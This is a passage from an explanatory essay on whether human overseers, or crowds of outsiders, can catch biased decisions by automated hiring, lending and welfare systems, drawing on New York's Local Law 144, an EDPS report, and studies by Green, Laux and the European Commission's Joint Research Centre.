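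New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, instead barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor had tested it for bias within the previous year. The audit mainly compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. This can reveal a disparity that no individual applicant could see, but it requires no judgements from lay people. The audit also doesn't have to cover age, so it could miss the fault that led to the "frail" tag.

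### How well individual overseers perform

The AI Act's oversight rules assume that a trained person with authority can notice a bad decision and correct it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed such policies and concluded from existing research that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. People follow an algorithm's advice too readily in some settings and distrust it too much in others, and they are poor at judging whether its predictions are accurate. Green would require public bodies to show by experiment that their proposed oversight works.

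The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, is similarly cautious. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists.

Overseers may also lack the time or the freedom to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. The rules let advisers override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

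A low override rate can mean that people defer to a system, or that they agree with it because it is usually right. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. To distinguish the two explanations, an auditor would have to look at what officers did when the system was wrong.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre came closer to testing this in an experiment with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some participants received no AI advice, while others received advice from a system that either was or was not designed to reduce bias. EDPS reports that participants were no more inclined to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied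 them.

The competence, training and authority that the AI Act requires allow an employee to override a discriminatory recommendation, but they don't give her a reason to do it if her employer benefits from the discrimination. Suitable intentions are one of four conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS paper adopts from Sterz and colleagues. The others are access to relevant information, a way to intervene and the freedom to use it.

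Laux, whose proposals the paper also summarises, assumes that overseers may be incompetent or biased. Under these proposals, organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions and keep each institution's powers narrow. People could challenge the oversight in court, and organisations would have to publish how it works and how well it performs in tests. EDPS warns that these measures may still fail if the organisation's own norms are biased.

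### Would a crowd do better?

None of this evidence compares a crowd with a designated overseer. A crowd does have some of the features Laux wants. It involves many people, and organisers can recruit a new crowd for each exercise. Outsiders also have less reason than employees to protect the company. But if the company pays them and writes the instructions, they may apply its standards, as some workers in the hate-speech study by Hettiachchi and colleagues did.

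Adding more people wouldn't by itself solve the problem that the Joint Research Centre found, because a crowd can amplify its members' ability to recognise unfair advice only if they already have some. Suppose 101 people vote independently on whether to accept an AI system's advice, and each has a 60% chance of accepting it whether it is fair or unfair. A majority will accept both kinds about 98% of the time. If each person's chance of accepting unfair advice is 45% instead, a majority will accept it about 16% of the time.

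Timing is another limitation. For systems that make too many decisions to check individually, EDPS considers reviewing a sample afterwards. It warns that this may reveal harm only after it has happened, and that people outside the sample may get no help. Most crowd audits have the same limits. A crowd that finds a fault in March can't restore a job that an applicant lost in January, though its finding may prompt the company to review her case.

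EDPS also recommends collecting feedback from affected people through forms, appeals and anonymous reports, then telling them what changed as a result. It expects this to expose blind spots and patterns of bias, but cites no test of whether it does.

Researchers could run such a test by showing the Joint Research Centre's fair and unfair recommendations to groups of outsiders, including people who had been refused jobs or loans, and comparing each group's majority verdicts with the professionals' decisions. For systems already in use, organisers could adapt a method from X-ray security screening, in which software inserts images of fictional threats to keep screeners alert and record what they miss. Organisers could plant known bad decisions among real ones and count how many the company's overseers and a crowd each caught.
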